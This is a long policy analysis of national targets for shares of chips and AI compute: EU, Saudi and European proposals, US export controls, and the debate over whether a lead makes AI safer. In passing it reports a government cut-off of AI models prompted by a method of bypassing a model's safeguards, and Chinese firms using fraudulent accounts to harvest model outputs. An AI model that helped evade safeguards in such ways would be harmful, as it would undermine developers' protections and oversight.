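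European countries may also be bidding against each other. The Netherlands gave two chip companies €3.1 billion in tax reductions between 2018 and 2022, while EU funding for the Dutch industry averaged €66 million a year. The auditors warn that uncoordinated tax breaks could make member states compete, as does the Commission in its 2026 assessment, which cites the risk of duplicated efforts and "subsidy races". Neither document measures how much money countries have wasted by outbidding one another.

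Evidence of duplicate plants is weaker still. Several governments want their own leading-edge factories, including Japan, whose Rapidus project aims to make 2-nanometre chips by 2027. But companies have been unwilling to build without customers. The auditors counted 13 current or possible European projects of the innovative type that the Chips Act favours. Only two would make chips below 5 nanometres, and the chipmaker behind them had put both on hold. In 2025 Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany, reportedly because demand was weak (German Marshall Fund, *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*). Duplication is also not always wasteful, because a second plant in another region can keep making chips if a war or an earthquake stops the first.

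A more likely harm from the European target is that it drew attention to the wrong chips. The shortages during the pandemic were mostly of older types, so a goal for cutting-edge production would not have kept car factories open. European companies also expected to keep buying mainly older chips.

There is strong evidence that governments keep a percentage target after it becomes unreachable. In July 2024 the Commission published a forecast of 11.7%, well below its 20% target. When the auditors reported in April 2025, Annemie Turtelboom, who led the audit, called the target "essentially aspirational" (van Gerven, 2025, *EU Chips Act “needs a reality check,” say auditors*). The Council of the European Union, where national governments meet, then welcomed the audit in a text that also repeated the target of "at least 20%". In March 2026 the industry association DigitalEurope (2026) asked the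 Commission to replace the "unrealistic" number, but the June proposal still referred to it. The cloud goal was already out of reach in the Commission's own scenarios when it appeared.

A government loses little by keeping a market-share target if nobody punishes it for missing. Dropping the target would mean admitting failure and could weaken the case for more money. An official quoted in Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes, what about budget* takes a more favourable view, saying that the world market doubled and the first act at least kept Europe's share from falling.

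### Share targets between allies

The allies' goals for their shares of advanced chips cannot all be met. Taiwan wants 80% by 2033, the Biden administration expected almost 30% by 2032, and Europe wants 20% by 2030. The dates and definitions differ, but the shares add up to about 130% before counting Japan or South Korea. This has not led to an endless buildup, because Europe planned a 30% increase in capacity although its target required one of about 270%, and it did not make up the difference.

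Europe can tolerate that gap partly because it does not expect Taiwan or the United States to attack it. The American target for Japan had more effect because Washington could impose tariffs and MITI could press a fairly small number of buyers. Even then, the pressure affected trade and did not start a race to build. American limits on chip exports to China differ because they concern a possible enemy.

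In these cases, the closest thing to a safety effect is pressure to loosen environmental rules. The auditors note that a recent American law was meant to ease environmental requirements for chip projects. Europe's industry association has asked for exemptions from some chemical rules, arguing that looser rules elsewhere would put its members at a disadvantage. Yet the Commission says that European plants still work under stricter standards than most competitors and typically recycle 75–85% of their water. Nobody has tied any of these changes to a share goal. A chipmaker that gets ahead also doesn't expose every other country to a disaster, so these governments never faced the choice between speed and shared risk that is central to models of AI races.

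## Proposals for Europe and Saudi Arabia to hold a set share of world compute

Since early 2025, researchers in Europe and a state-backed company in Saudi Arabia have proposed goals for AI compute that resemble the EU's 20% goal for advanced chips. *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025), a paper for the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, suggested that Europe aim for 16% of the world's AI compute by 2030 and that France aim for a tenth of America's by 2028. The scenario *Europe 2031*, published on 11 June 2026, proposes that Europe hold 15% by 2031, up from about 5%.

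Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created the AI company Humain in May 2025. The National's *Saudi Arabia wants to power 7% of global AI* (2025) reported that Humain aimed to handle 7% of the world's AI training and use by 2030. A few months later, Kahn (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* an aim of 6% by 2034, which would make Humain the largest provider outside the United States and China.

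| Goal | Deadline | Gigawatts | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe: 16% of world AI compute | 2030 | 20 | €500–700 billion |
| France: 10% of American AI compute | 2028 | 5–6 | €200–300 billion |
| Europe: 15% of world AI compute | 2031 | 55 | None given |
| Humain: 7% of world AI compute | 2030 | 1.9 | None given |
| Humain: 6% of world AI compute | 2034 | 6.6 | $77 billion |

The gigawatt and dollar figures for Humain come from EnterpriseAM's summary of a Financial Times interview with the company's chief executive, Tareq Amin. The range for France combines two estimates by Doan and colleagues, who give €200–250 billion in their summary and €250–300 billion in the main text.

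Both European proposals base their target shares on the size of the economy, not on an estimate of how much compute Europe needs. Doan and colleagues chose 16% because it is Europe's share of world output, and 10% because it is the ratio of France's economy to America's. Europe 2031 treats 15% as a step towards about 25%, which it gives as Europe's share of world GDP. The two proposals probably give different figures for Europe's share because they define Europe or measure output differently.

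### What the percentages mean in gigawatts

A 16% share of world AI compute in 2030 could be anywhere from 6.4 GW to 47 GW, depending on which forecast of the world total is used. Doan and colleagues' 20 GW is 16% of 125 GW. They also cite a forecast that AI will use about 40 GW worldwide in 2030, and 16% of that is 6.4 GW. *Sovereign AI* (Schaubroeck, 2026) presents a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey of about 220 GW for all data centres in 2030, with about 70% of it for AI, so a 16% share would be 25 GW. Europe 2031's growth rates imply just under 300 GW of AI compute in 2030, and 16% of that is 47 GW.

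Europe is on course to build about 20 GW anyway. Europe 2031's database of existing and announced AI data centres puts Europe at around 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. Europe would then reach Doan and colleagues' amount a year late, but it would have less than 6% of the world total instead of 16%.

This assumes that companies build most of what they have announced. AI World counts 101 publicly known AI compute projects in Europe and estimates that France would have about 2.4 GW if it carried out its current plans. Europe 2031's figures imply almost 8 GW for France by 2031, possibly because they cover a longer period. Even 8 GW would be about 3% of the American capacity in the same forecast.

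The cost estimates are also rough. Doan and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips costs €40–50 billion to install, so 20 GW would cost €800 billion to €1 trillion. Their total of €500–700 billion makes sense only if prices fall or some of the chips are older. Europe 2031 gives no total. At €40–50 billion per gigawatt, going from 2 GW to 55 GW would cost €2.1–2.7 trillion, though American companies would pay for much of it.

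### Humain's percentages and its plans

Humain's percentages don't match its building plans. The 1.9 GW it plans for 2030 would be 7% of a world total of 27 GW, but the world already had about 30 GW at the start of 2026. The 6.6 GW it plans for 2034 would be only 1.8% of the world total, even if that total stopped growing at the 370 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031. A 6% share of that total would be 22 GW.

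The $77 billion cost also seems to leave out most of the chips. It comes to about $12 million per megawatt, close to the $11–12 million that Amin gives as the usual cost of building a data centre in *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026). He adds that some large customers buy their own chips. At Doan and colleagues' price per gigawatt, 6.6 GW with chips would cost €260–330 billion.

Humain's motive is mainly commercial. Saudi Arabia has cheap energy, plenty of land and quick permits, and Kahn reports that Humain expects to run AI software for 30% less than the United States can. Amin told Martin that customers buy all of Humain's capacity before he installs it, and that he matches construction to signed contracts because lenders ask who the buyers are. He would build faster if the crown prince asked him to. But the plan doesn't require Humain to add capacity when another country does, so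 in practice the company has an absolute target.

Humain says it is on track to reach 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centres of all kinds in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Humain has agreed to build a 500 MW site for Elon Musk's company xAI. But it needs American permission to import chips, and the wealth fund wants its companies to rely less on state money. War is another risk. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain.

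### The Commission's absolute goal

The EU's own goal for data centres is set in terms of its own capacity, not a share of world compute. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to meet its needs by 2035. In March, Virkkunen (2026), the Commission vice-president who answered Parliament's questions on the plan, had given 2030 as the date for tripling, so the proposal moved that deadline back by one to three years. It becomes law only if Parliament and the national governments both agree (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

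The goal covers all data centres, including those that store files and run websites. The Commission would track the EU's capacity, its users' demand and the gap between them.

The argument for the goal still relied partly on comparison with the United States. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) argued that Europe has too few data centres, noting that the United States has a similar GDP but twice Europe's share of world capacity.

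Tripling Europe's data centre capacity, the Commission's goal, would do little more than keep its share of all data centre capacity steady, since the McKinsey forecast that Schaubroeck presents has world capacity growing 2.7-fold between 2025 and 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts much faster growth in AI compute, about twelvefold by 2031. Europe could therefore reach the Commission's goal and still lose much of its share of AI compute, unless most of the new capacity were for AI.

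Daan Juijn, who co-wrote Europe 2031, calls the Commission's plan "too little, too late" in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The Commission expects the expansion to cost €200 billion by 2036, mostly private money. Juijn says the big American cloud companies spend that much on AI data centres in one quarter of 2026. His comparison shows how far Europe is behind, but it doesn't establish how much capacity Europe needs.

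### Whose share would fall

Europe 2031 compares the 15% plan with a default path on which current policies continue.

| Share of world AI compute in 2031 | Default path | With the European plan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 60% |
| China | 15% | 13.5% |
| Europe | Just over 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 11% | Slightly less |

The figures are approximate, since the United States and China alone lose a combined 10.5 percentage points, slightly more than Europe gains. With the world total at 370 GW, the United States would have about 33 GW less than on the default path and China about 6 GW less.

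The United States would lose 13% of the capacity it would otherwise have, and China would lose a similar share, 10%. The United States would then have 4.4 times China's capacity instead of 4.6 times, so the plan would hardly change the comparison that the two governments probably care about most.

The table also counts compute by location. Europe 2031 proposes working with American cloud companies, so they would still own much of the new capacity. The American share might hardly fall if compute were counted by ownership. Washington would have more reason to object if Europe could stop American companies from using the chips, and the plan includes some control of this kind.

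The plan conflicts more directly with the interests of Gulf countries, because Europe 2031 expects some chips that would have gone to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates to go to Europe instead.

### Whether European demand would add to supply

Europe 2031 argues that hosting more compute in Europe would probably not change the world total, because chip production is already close to its limit. But by its own figures, the world's EUV lithography machines could in theory make more than twice the AI compute it forecasts. Europe's plan requires 34 GW more than the default path, or about 4% of what those machines could make. If Europe paid enough, chipmakers could switch that much capacity from other products to AI chips, although the supply of memory and chip packaging would have to increase too.

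The effect on supply depends on who pays. If an American company builds in Portugal instead of Virginia, it moves an order it would have placed anyway. But Europe 2031 also calls for public and private investment on a scale Europe has never attempted in peacetime, and some of this would be new demand. New buyers would mostly raise prices at first, but most of the extra capacity would start running in 2030 and 2031, so manufacturers would have about four years to increase production. The claim that supply would not change seems reasonable for data centres that move to Europe, but too strong for those funded by new European money.

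To estimate a rough upper limit on the effect, we assume that every other country builds as much as on the default path, so all of Europe's extra compute adds to the world total. Europe would then need 62 GW to hold 15%, and the world would have 411 GW instead of 370 GW, or 11% more. Europe 2031 expects compute to be growing 25% a year by 2031, so the increase equals about half a year of growth.

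The effect on AI research would probably be smaller. Frederike Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* describes the planned data centres as mainly for running models rather than training them. Running models can still speed up research, because customers' payments help fund it.

Faster grid connections in Europe could also bring chips into service earlier. But Europe 2031 notes that companies might accept a longer wait in Europe for political reasons, which would delay the chips.

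### Dependence and the order of June 2026

Both European proposals aim to reduce dependence on other countries. Doan and colleagues compare access to computing power with access to coal during the Industrial Revolution and warn that a cut-off could paralyse hospitals, energy companies and the military. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments will hesitate to restrict a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute.

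On 12 June 2026, one day after the scenario came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government seemed to be worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

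The cut-off affected close allies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access without notice, and that Britain asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance". A Commission spokesperson responded mildly, telling Euronews (2026) that such models bring large benefits but also serious cybersecurity concerns. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the ban as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

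The episode is good evidence that the US government can cut off its allies without warning, but weaker evidence for building data centres, because the order applied to people by nationality, regardless of where the chips were. A German engineer would have lost access to Fable 5 even if it had been running in Portugal.

More chips could still help as a bargaining tool. With 15% of the world's compute on its soil, Europe could threaten to cut off the American companies that use it. But such a threat would invite retaliation, and Kaltheuner doubts that any promise of access would hold. She points out that in the scenario itself, the United States halves Europe's compute allocation in 2029 because chips are scarce, and no legal guarantee could prevent that.

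Data centres would protect Europe better if it also had models that nobody could switch off. Amin told Martin that Humain relies on open models, which it can download and run itself, so that it can cope with any geopolitical situation. After the June order, French leaders called for more support for Mistral, a French AI company. Kaltheuner cites an estimate that other models now catch up with the most advanced ones in three or four months on average. If so, a country with its own chips and a good open model would lose fairly little if it were cut off from the most advanced models. It would need enough compute for its own users rather than a fixed share of the world's.

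### Objections from Weiler and others

Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies foreign policy, argues in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (2026) that the scenario treats competition as inevitable and assumes that countries cannot agree to slow down. She thinks readers may not notice these assumptions because the story is gripping. She also worries that more data centres could speed up AI development and weaken European standards.

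One reader replied on the same page, comparing the scenario to a fire alarm rather than a fire-safety report and arguing that Europe cannot do much about concentrated power or international coordination without some power of its own. Europe 2031 makes a similar case in its FAQ, saying that it deliberately focused on sovereignty because Europe needs leverage before it can reduce the risks of AI. Weiler answered that the means affect the ends, since a huge buildout could speed up development, strengthen American AI companies and take money and attention away from other policies.

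The plan would probably add little to the race between the United States and China, though Weiler is right that it takes that race as given. Juijn assumes that Europe has already lost the competition to build the most advanced language models. A 15% target requires Europe to add only 0.18 GW for every gigawatt that others add, and the more ambitious aim of 25% would require 0.33 GW.

Kaltheuner has almost the opposite worry about supply. She argues that new capacity in Europe would come at the expense of the United States, the Gulf states and Europe 2031's own proposed partners, such as Canada and Japan. If supply is fixed, the plan takes chips from those partners but doesn't speed up AI. If supply can grow, the plan takes less from them but adds to the world's compute. The two objections therefore cannot both apply fully, but each probably applies in part.

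Another reader, pmanen, sees a contradiction in warning that Europe could become a vassal of the United States and then proposing to build more American infrastructure in Europe. Juijn told Science|Business that he would prefer European-owned data centres but does not think they are feasible yet. He regards American partners as an interim solution while Europe builds its own cloud industry.

### Weaker rules or stronger enforcement

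The proposals ask for looser rules on building. Doan and colleagues say a data centre in France takes at least five years to set up, and they want faster permits and grid connections. Europe 2031 proposes special economic zones, "radically streamlined permitting" and more flexible labour laws. The Commission would also have member states create zones with faster permits, but would keep sustainability requirements.

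Kaltheuner expects the American companies to demand more, including tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity, as they do in American states. Electricity would be a constraint because, by her calculation, 55 GW running all year would use about 480 terawatt-hours, more than Germany's total consumption in 2024. Weiler also worries about environmental and labour standards, although she says she has not researched the question.

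None of these changes directly weakens rules on AI safety. A reader on Weiler's page points out that the EU's recent loosening of its AI rules is separate from permits for data centres. But a company deciding where to spend billions could ask for gentler enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

Juijn thinks more compute in Europe would help it enforce the AI Act. The Act works because American companies don't want to lose European customers. If compute becomes very scarce, he argues, these companies can sell all they have elsewhere and will have little reason to accept European rules. Europe 2031 also expresses hope that a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could demand safer models.

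Both effects seem plausible, but at different times. While Europe is trying to attract investment, companies have more bargaining power. Once they have built data centers, they can move the chips but not the buildings or grid connections, so Europe can be stricter. The danger is that Europe signs away its right to be stricter later while it is still trying to attract investment, especially if countries compete for the same projects.

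### What the proposals say about safety spending

Neither European proposal sets aside money or compute for AI safety. Doan and colleagues argue for investing to gain growth and independence, and they discuss regulation mainly as a source of delay. They admit that the cost "will inevitably mean giving up other initiatives" but do not say which. Safety research could be one of them, though Doan and colleagues do not suggest cutting it.

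Europe 2031 takes the danger far more seriously. In its answers to common questions, it says that advanced AI could lead to human extinction and supports the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But none of its five recommendations is to fund safety research. It expects Europe to use its leverage for safety later, which depends on future governments wanting to.

Amin's interview with Martin covers energy prices, customers, finance and open models, but not safety. The Commission's proposal leaves protection of health and safety to the AI Act.

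A plan for more compute can include safety spending. *AI preparedness*, a set of policy proposals for Europe from the Centre for Future Generations, makes a large investment in AI safety science the first of its seven recommendations. It also calls for a jointly governed research institution with enough compute to compete at the frontier. Europe 2031 could include a similar safety investment with little effect on its other aims. Setting aside 1% of its 55 GW for safety would provide 0.55 GW, more than a quarter of the AI compute that Europe is likely to have at the end of 2026.

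## United States rules that fix shares of compute or protect a lead

The United States has put relative limits on compute into its export rules, whereas the European and Saudi goals describe what their backers hope to build. It can do this because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. The rules mostly restrict other countries and do not commit the United States to build anything. They provide evidence on how rivals respond when the leading country tries to protect its lead, and on whether a large lead makes that country more careful.

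### As large a lead as possible

The doctrine behind the rules dates from a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Sullivan said that American export controls had followed a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic and memory chips. He added that the sanctions on Russia showed export controls could also weaken an adversary.

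The following month the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Seismic Shift*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, links these controls to Sullivan's speech and describes their aim as slowing Chinese development dramatically, if not freezing it.

A country that wants to be two generations ahead can use any lead beyond that for safety or give it up in a deal, but a country that wants the largest possible lead has no extra to use in these ways.

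This doctrine implies a sensitivity to a rival's gains (r) that depends on what "lead" means. If it means the difference between the two countries' compute, each unit that China gains cancels one American unit, so r is 1. If it means the ratio, and the United States has nine times as much compute as China, each Chinese unit cancels nine American ones, so r is 9. Either value rules out cooperation on equal terms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Sullivan was explaining a change in export policy, not stating a formula, and American officials have since approved sales that a strict reading of the doctrine would forbid.

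### Half at home and 7% in any one country

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips almost freely, while China and other adversaries remained barred from buying them. Most of the world was in a middle tier, with limits on how much computing power it could import.

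The rule's percentages applied to companies. An American cloud company could get general permission to build data centres in most countries without a licence for each project, but had to keep its own compute within three limits. The table shows what each limit would have meant for a company of Google's size. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, or roughly 7.5 GW in early 2026.

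| Limit on a company's compute | Needed elsewhere for each gigawatt | Maximum for a company with 7.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50% outside the United States | 1 GW in the United States | 3.75 GW |
| At most 25% outside the United States and close allies | 3 GW in the United States or close allies | 1.9 GW |
| At most 7% in any one middle-tier country | 13.3 GW anywhere else | 0.5 GW |

A company would have needed more than 14 GW of AI compute worldwide to build a 1 GW campus in India. That is almost half of the world's AI compute in early 2026.

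Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the rule as a mix of relative shares and absolute caps. The absolute caps limited each middle-tier country to importing about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments could double this to 100,000 by aligning their export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, alone was running about 100,000 chips of a newer type. Companies based in middle-tier countries could get more chips if they accepted security checks and promised not to use the chips for purposes such as mass surveillance.

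The percentages were fractions of each company's own compute, so they did not require anyone to keep up with a rival. A company could comply by building less abroad. Winter-Levy expected the rule to encourage data centres in the United States, but he thought it made sense only if the country reformed its permits and energy supply. If American grid connections were slow, the rule would have delayed projects abroad as well. The rule therefore seems more likely to have moved compute than to have sped up the buildout.

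But the rule could have created a zero-sum contest among middle-tier countries. Together they could host only a quarter of an American company's compute, so once the company reached that limit, a new data centre in India would have left less room for one in the Gulf.

### Withdrawal and replacement

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, and Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Both companies stood to lose sales, but opponents also argued that countries in the middle tier, which included India and roughly 20 NATO members, would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials answered that China could not meet its own demand and had few advanced chips to export. Winter-Levy adds that Huawei, China's main AI chip company, did not appear to have equipped any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips.

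The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that the Commerce Department issued the same day, including advice to companies on keeping chips from being diverted. The department also promised a new system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the decision came amid protests from industry and American allies, and the department had not decided what form the new system would take. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

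A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of it. The new rule contains no percentages and focuses mainly on who uses a chip. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre, in any country, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or any other country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equal to about 760 H100s.

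Chinese companies could rent such chips abroad because of a 2009 Commerce Department opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that the company Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the United States.

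The United States thus went from limiting where its companies' chips are located to limiting who can use them. The new threshold is also a fixed amount, so a Chinese company's access does not grow when American companies build more.

### The H200 cap

Another American rule does set a ratio between the United States and China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export office changed its policy on sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's newest at the time. The office used to presume it would refuse licences for these sales, but it now decides case by case. The new policy also covers chips with similar or lower performance.

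The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps the total computing power of each product that goes to China and Macau at 50% of the amount US customers have received since the product's launch. For 600,000 H200s to go to China, US customers must have received at least 1.2 million. China can therefore get at most a third of the two countries' combined total of each product.

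The cap compares the two countries one product at a time, so American purchases of newer chips do not count, and China's overall share of compute is not limited. If American customers stop buying the H200, China's allowance stops growing and the ratio becomes a fixed limit. The rule doesn't make either country build more, since only the seller has to comply.

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. These conditions assume a fixed supply of chips, at least in the short run. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyers must not give the Chinese military access to them.

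The H200 rule lets China buy an older chip in limited numbers while the United States keeps the newest for itself, so it is closer to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected than to his own doctrine. The export office still justified the rule by the need to maintain American technological superiority, the same general aim that the Biden administration had used to support a very different policy.

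The cap appears to remain in force, because Morrison Foerster's list of the November 2026 changes does not include it. But it has little effect now. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

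American officials disagree about how many AI chips to sell to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of moving too slowly to close loopholes. The bureau then announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the White House had forced the Commerce Department to act. A rival trying to judge how much the United States objects to its gains will get different signals from different departments.

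### China's refusal of American chips

Washington approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted the imports, which was unexpected for a country in a race for compute. Several large companies each obtained about 10,000 chips, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

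An H200 performs as many 8-bit operations as an H100 (its advantage is in memory), so the chips in Hong Kong equal about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Beijing was holding back chips that could have raised that stock by about 30% while Chinese companies needed more compute. A government that wanted the largest possible share of compute this year would have let the chips in. Beijing seems to have put independence from American suppliers first.

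Critics of the American controls had predicted that the rules would help Chinese chipmakers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* sets out their argument. Chinese chips could not compete with Nvidia's, so Chinese designers had too few customers to reach the scale they needed to improve. When the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, Chinese designers gained those customers. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also push buyers toward Chinese chips, which suggests that China's leaders find the argument convincing.

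Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip output was 1–4% of American production in 2025 and will be 1–2% in 2026. China's output could still grow as this percentage falls. For example, if American production grew 2.5-fold and China's percentage fell from 2.5% to 1.5%, the midpoints of the two ranges, China would make 1.5 times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025.

The same researchers report that China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, and that a further package in 2024 was worth up to $47.5 billion. The largest American technology companies plan to spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026 alone. The Chinese and American figures cover different things, but they show that the Chinese state has not tried to match American spending on compute.

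### How much of this the American policy caused

China's campaign for its own chips began eight years before Sullivan's speech, so the new American doctrine cannot have started it. The 2024 package came after the controls and may partly be a response to them, but China would probably have kept paying for its chip industry anyway. Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that China has long wanted to avoid depending on any foreign power for industrial goods. In his view, it would copy American technology and develop its own even if it could buy freely.

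China's refusal of the H200 fits his view, since the United States was offering the chips and China still chose its own industry. But the refusal could also have resulted from the earlier controls. The United States had already cut Chinese companies off once, and if China's government expects that to happen again, it has good reason not to let its companies become dependent again.

The controls probably gave China more reason to make its own chips, but they also denied it some of the machines it needs to do so. China's low output suggests that the lack of machines has had the stronger effect so far. The added incentive could matter more over ten years, which is how long Alexander says China expects to need to catch up in chip production.

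The growth of smuggling and of renting chips abroad is easier to attribute to American policy. Chinese companies would have had little reason to rent Nvidia chips through a firm in Southeast Asia if they could have bought them at home. Competition moved to areas the rules did not cover, as it did under the naval treaties.

### Bargaining by the middle tier

Middle-tier countries hardly had time to respond to the Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration dropped it, so their later building plans provide little evidence of its effect. Protests by their governments and American companies succeeded in getting the rule dropped.

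The United Arab Emirates had already bargained from this position. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going there, because it worried that China would get access to them. After months of negotiations, the Emirati company G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and became a partner of Microsoft. In exchange it got Nvidia chips. Both sides gained, and the Emirates accepted a large American lead because they wanted the compute for themselves.

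Powell's model would predict this outcome for two countries that do not expect to fight each other. The Emirates have since become one of the fastest places to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large one takes 22 months from approval to operation there, compared with 24 in the United States, though the war in the region could lengthen the Emirati timeline.

Winter-Levy warned that other governments might see the American conditions as coercion. The November 2026 rule could renew this complaint, because Malaysia and Brazil now need licences for chips that American companies can import there without one.

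### Whether a lead buys safety

Phillips-Robins and colleagues defend an American and allied lead partly on safety grounds. They argue that a tighter race puts more pressure on democracies to cut corners, so a clear lead should leave more room for oversight. They also expect authoritarian governments to be more careless with AI because they suppress bad news, as happened before the Chernobyl disaster. The second argument would support a democratic lead even if it did not make democracies more careful.

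Export controls come closer than faster permits to producing the shift in relative progress that these researchers want, because controls don't have to increase the world's compute. But if a chip that China cannot buy goes to a leading American lab, the most advanced research speeds up while China's slows down, which widens the American lead and also makes new dangers appear faster.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that a lead lasts long enough to be worth racing for. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds rivals up. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company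 DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also train on a model's answers. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Both sides of this dispute think racing harms safety, but they disagree about whether a lead relieves the pressure to race. If rivals copy each advance within months, the leader cannot slow down without losing its lead.

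The argument about leaks applies less to compute than to models. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads, as in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Advanced chips depend on the same things, and anyone who copies an idea still needs chips to use it. A lead in compute could last for years even while the gap between the best models stays at a few months.

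A leader whose ideas leak also loses less of its lead by being cautious, because a follower that relies on those ideas slows down when the leader does, as in Gan's model of a pause. Arbel and Tokson's evidence is therefore a better argument against racing than against having a lead.

### Safety policy under a large lead

The United States has roughly nine times China's compute, but by Arbel and Tokson's account this lead has not made it more careful with AI. President Trump cancelled Biden's safety reporting requirements soon after taking office. His administration's AI plan, "Winning the Race", made global dominance its main goal and called for fewer rules. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI widely and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

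A large lead does not guarantee caution, but this record does not rule out some effect, because the same officials might have cut more if China had been closer. It also does not prove that fear of China caused the cuts. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race may be a convenient excuse for labs that want to neglect safety anyway. Alexander makes a similar point about policymakers. He notes that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, strongly opposed safety regulation and also worked to loosen controls on chip exports. Someone mainly concerned with the lead would have worried much more about chip exports than about safety regulation.

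In 2025, before Trump allowed H200 sales, Alexander estimated that safety rules would weaken the United States' position by only 1–2%. He started from the state laws then under discussion, which asked large companies to publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Two nonprofits that ran such tests had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million to comply, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected a leading model to cost. People at AI labs told him to multiply this by ten to account for delays and paperwork, which gave 1%. He added another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

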